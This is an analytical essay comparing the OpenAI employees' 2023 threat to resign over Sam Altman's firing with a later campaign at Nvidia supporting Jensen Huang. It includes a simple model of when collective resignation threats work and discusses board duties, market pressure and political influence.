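The planned share sale gave OpenAI's employees a financial reason to act together. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Staff at a private company have few other chances to sell their shares. After the board fired Altman, the sale was in doubt, and employees stood to lose a great deal if they stayed quietly under the old board. The sale went ahead once Altman was back.

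Nvidia's employees lost money too, but they could sell their vested shares on any trading day and their remaining grants kept most of their value, so they had less need than OpenAI's staff to act together to protect their finances.

### How a threat to quit together works

An employee who threatens to resign alone usually has little power, because the company can replace one person. When employees threaten to leave together, each departure would make the company less valuable to those who remain and the new workplace more attractive, so someone who would never leave alone may be willing to leave with everyone else.

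A simple model shows where the tipping point lies. Suppose that an employee has shares worth *s* still to receive, and that another employer offers *w* to replace them. Let *f* be the fraction of colleagues who leave, and *λ* the fraction of the company's value that would vanish if all of them did. Staying is then worth *s*(1 − *λf*), and leaving pays better when:

*f* > (1 − *w*/*s*)/*λ*

If the new employer matches the shares in full, *w* equals *s* and the right-hand side is zero. Leaving then makes sense as soon as anyone else goes. If the offer covers only half, and 90 percent of the company's value depends on its staff, more than 56 percent of colleagues must leave first. If only 40 percent of the value depends on them, the threshold is 125 percent, so no number of departures would make leaving worthwhile. The model leaves out salary, loyalty and the nuisance of changing jobs, but it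 shows why the new employer's offer matters so much.

A threat to quit can work even if it is a bluff, provided the board cannot safely dismiss it. The directors need not believe that everybody will leave. If OpenAI's board had put the chance of a mass departure at only one in five, and had expected it to destroy 90 percent of an $86 billion company, the expected loss would still have been about $15 billion.

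Employees who sign also don't have to leave if the board gives way. The main weakness of such a threat is therefore that people who would never resign can sign it too. To be believable, it needs backing such as a job offer, the names of senior colleagues or a few actual resignations. OpenAI's staff had all three by Monday.

### Which conditions held at OpenAI

OpenAI came close to the ideal case. Its value lay mostly in a few hundred researchers and engineers who knew how to build its models. Microsoft already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers it used, so employees who moved to Microsoft could have continued much of the same work there with Altman and Brockman.

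Doubts about the offer remained. Scott had made a public promise, but 770 people had no signed contracts, and many disliked the idea of working for a much larger company. A determined board might have waited a week to see how many went.

The nonprofit structure might have helped the directors to do so. Their duty was to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, not to protect the value of anyone's shares. The letter's signatories accused them of saying that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". If the directors believed that, they had little reason to give in to a threat to ruin it. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have lost control of the research as well as the business, and could hardly have served its mission.

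### Which conditions held at Nvidia

Large numbers of Nvidia employees supported Huang, but neither the open letter nor Khalil's warning committed anyone to leave. *There's a Burgeoning 'Stand With Jensen' Movement* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the letter's central line, "We demand the NVIDIA Board Bring Jensen Back", and likens the campaign's tone to that of a grassroots political movement.

*Musk, Altman, Ackman and Burry react to Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an outsider, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick, had promised to appear at Nvidia's headquarters with a "wafer-encrusted megaphone" and call for a walkout. On 23 November he posted a picture of the megaphone and wrote that he would save it for another day. Even a successful walkout would have been weaker than a mass resignation, because employees who walk out normally expect to come back.

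No company offered to hire Nvidia's staff, as Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's. Elon Musk said on social media that it "would be an honor" to hire Huang, but his offer was to Huang alone, and Wright advised readers to treat it sceptically. Few employers could have hired even 10,500 people, about a quarter of Nvidia's workforce, at short notice.

The forger of the 13 November letter invented two things the real campaign lacked, a group of senior people ready to leave and somewhere for them to go. 東森美洲電視's *「輝達高層集體逼宮」嗆跳槽SpaceX* (2026) describes a version in which the signatories would join a SpaceX project called Terafab, led by Huang and Musk. The letter would have been a serious threat if the signatures and an offer from Musk had been real. X noted on posts of the letter that no report had confirmed it. Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice-president for applied deep learning research, denied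 any part in it, according to the Russian games site PlayGround.ru.

Nvidia's value also depends less on its staff staying together than OpenAI's did. A team that left for a competitor could take its knowledge but could not lawfully take Nvidia's chip designs, and it would still need customers, software and manufacturing capacity at TSMC. Nvidia could probably have lost several hundred ordinary engineers without much lasting damage.

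It could not be as relaxed about the few engineers Khalil had called irreplaceable. They may well have met the conditions for an effective threat, since their knowledge was scarce and other employers would have wanted them, but there is no public evidence that they made one.

### The case for the comparison

The cases look more alike in how the boards acted. Both boards parted with a celebrated leader with almost no explanation, so employees came up with their own. Neither board had a successor whom staff and investors readily accepted. Both reinstated the old chief executive before outside lawyers had finished investigating.

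Candour was also an issue in both cases, which weakens Wright's distinction between leadership and private life. OpenAI's directors had accused Altman of lacking candour, and Nvidia's directors had apparently doubted Huang's.

Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI in 2023, and Huang's stake in Nvidia was too small to control the company, so neither man owed his return to voting power. Each had supporters who considered him indispensable and an outside ally whom the board could not ignore, Microsoft in Altman's case and President Trump in Huang's. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump as telling CNBC, "Basically, I was represented at the board."

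OpenAI's example may have helped Nvidia's employees by making a vague warning more credible. Any director who read Khalil's letter would have known that nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and that most of the directors involved had lost their seats. No director has said that this mattered.

Nvidia's board was also, in principle, easier to threaten than OpenAI's. Kahl explains that under the law of Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. They must inform themselves properly and not act at the bidding of outsiders, but courts give them wide latitude when they decide in good faith. If Nvidia's directors believed that important engineers would leave, they were entitled to treat that as a reason to reinstate Huang. OpenAI's directors could not put the company's value first so easily.

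### Where the comparison fails

The order of events is the best argument against treating Huang's return as a second staff revolt. OpenAI's board gave way two days after employees threatened to leave. Nvidia's chair, however, publicly ruled out reinstatement the day after Khalil's letter became news, when the open letter already had about 180,000 signatures, so something else had to change before the directors voted to reinstate Huang.

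*Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026) describes the petition, the refusal, the falling share price and then Trump's help, in that order. By Friday 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen more than 10 percent from its recent high, and fears were growing that an AI bubble was bursting. OpenAI had no public share price in 2023, so its directors did not face daily stock market reactions to their decisions. Huamani and Madhani write that Nvidia's board acted "apparently at the behest" of Trump. The headline of Chittum (2026), *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession*, lists three possible causes, none of which is a staff revolt.

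OpenAI's employees demanded that the whole board resign, and three of the four directors who had removed Altman did. Nvidia's employees used their open letter to ask the directors to change their decision. The directors could do that without giving up their seats, so they had much less to lose by reversing course than OpenAI's directors had.

Reinstating Huang before the investigation is finished may cause problems later. Kahl doubts that the directors could remove him a second time, even if their investigation goes badly for him, and quotes Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, who said they were choosing to "roll the dice" on its results. Nvidia's directors have to judge the findings after accepting Huang's resignation and then voting to undo it, whereas OpenAI's new directors had not made the original decision that they reviewed.
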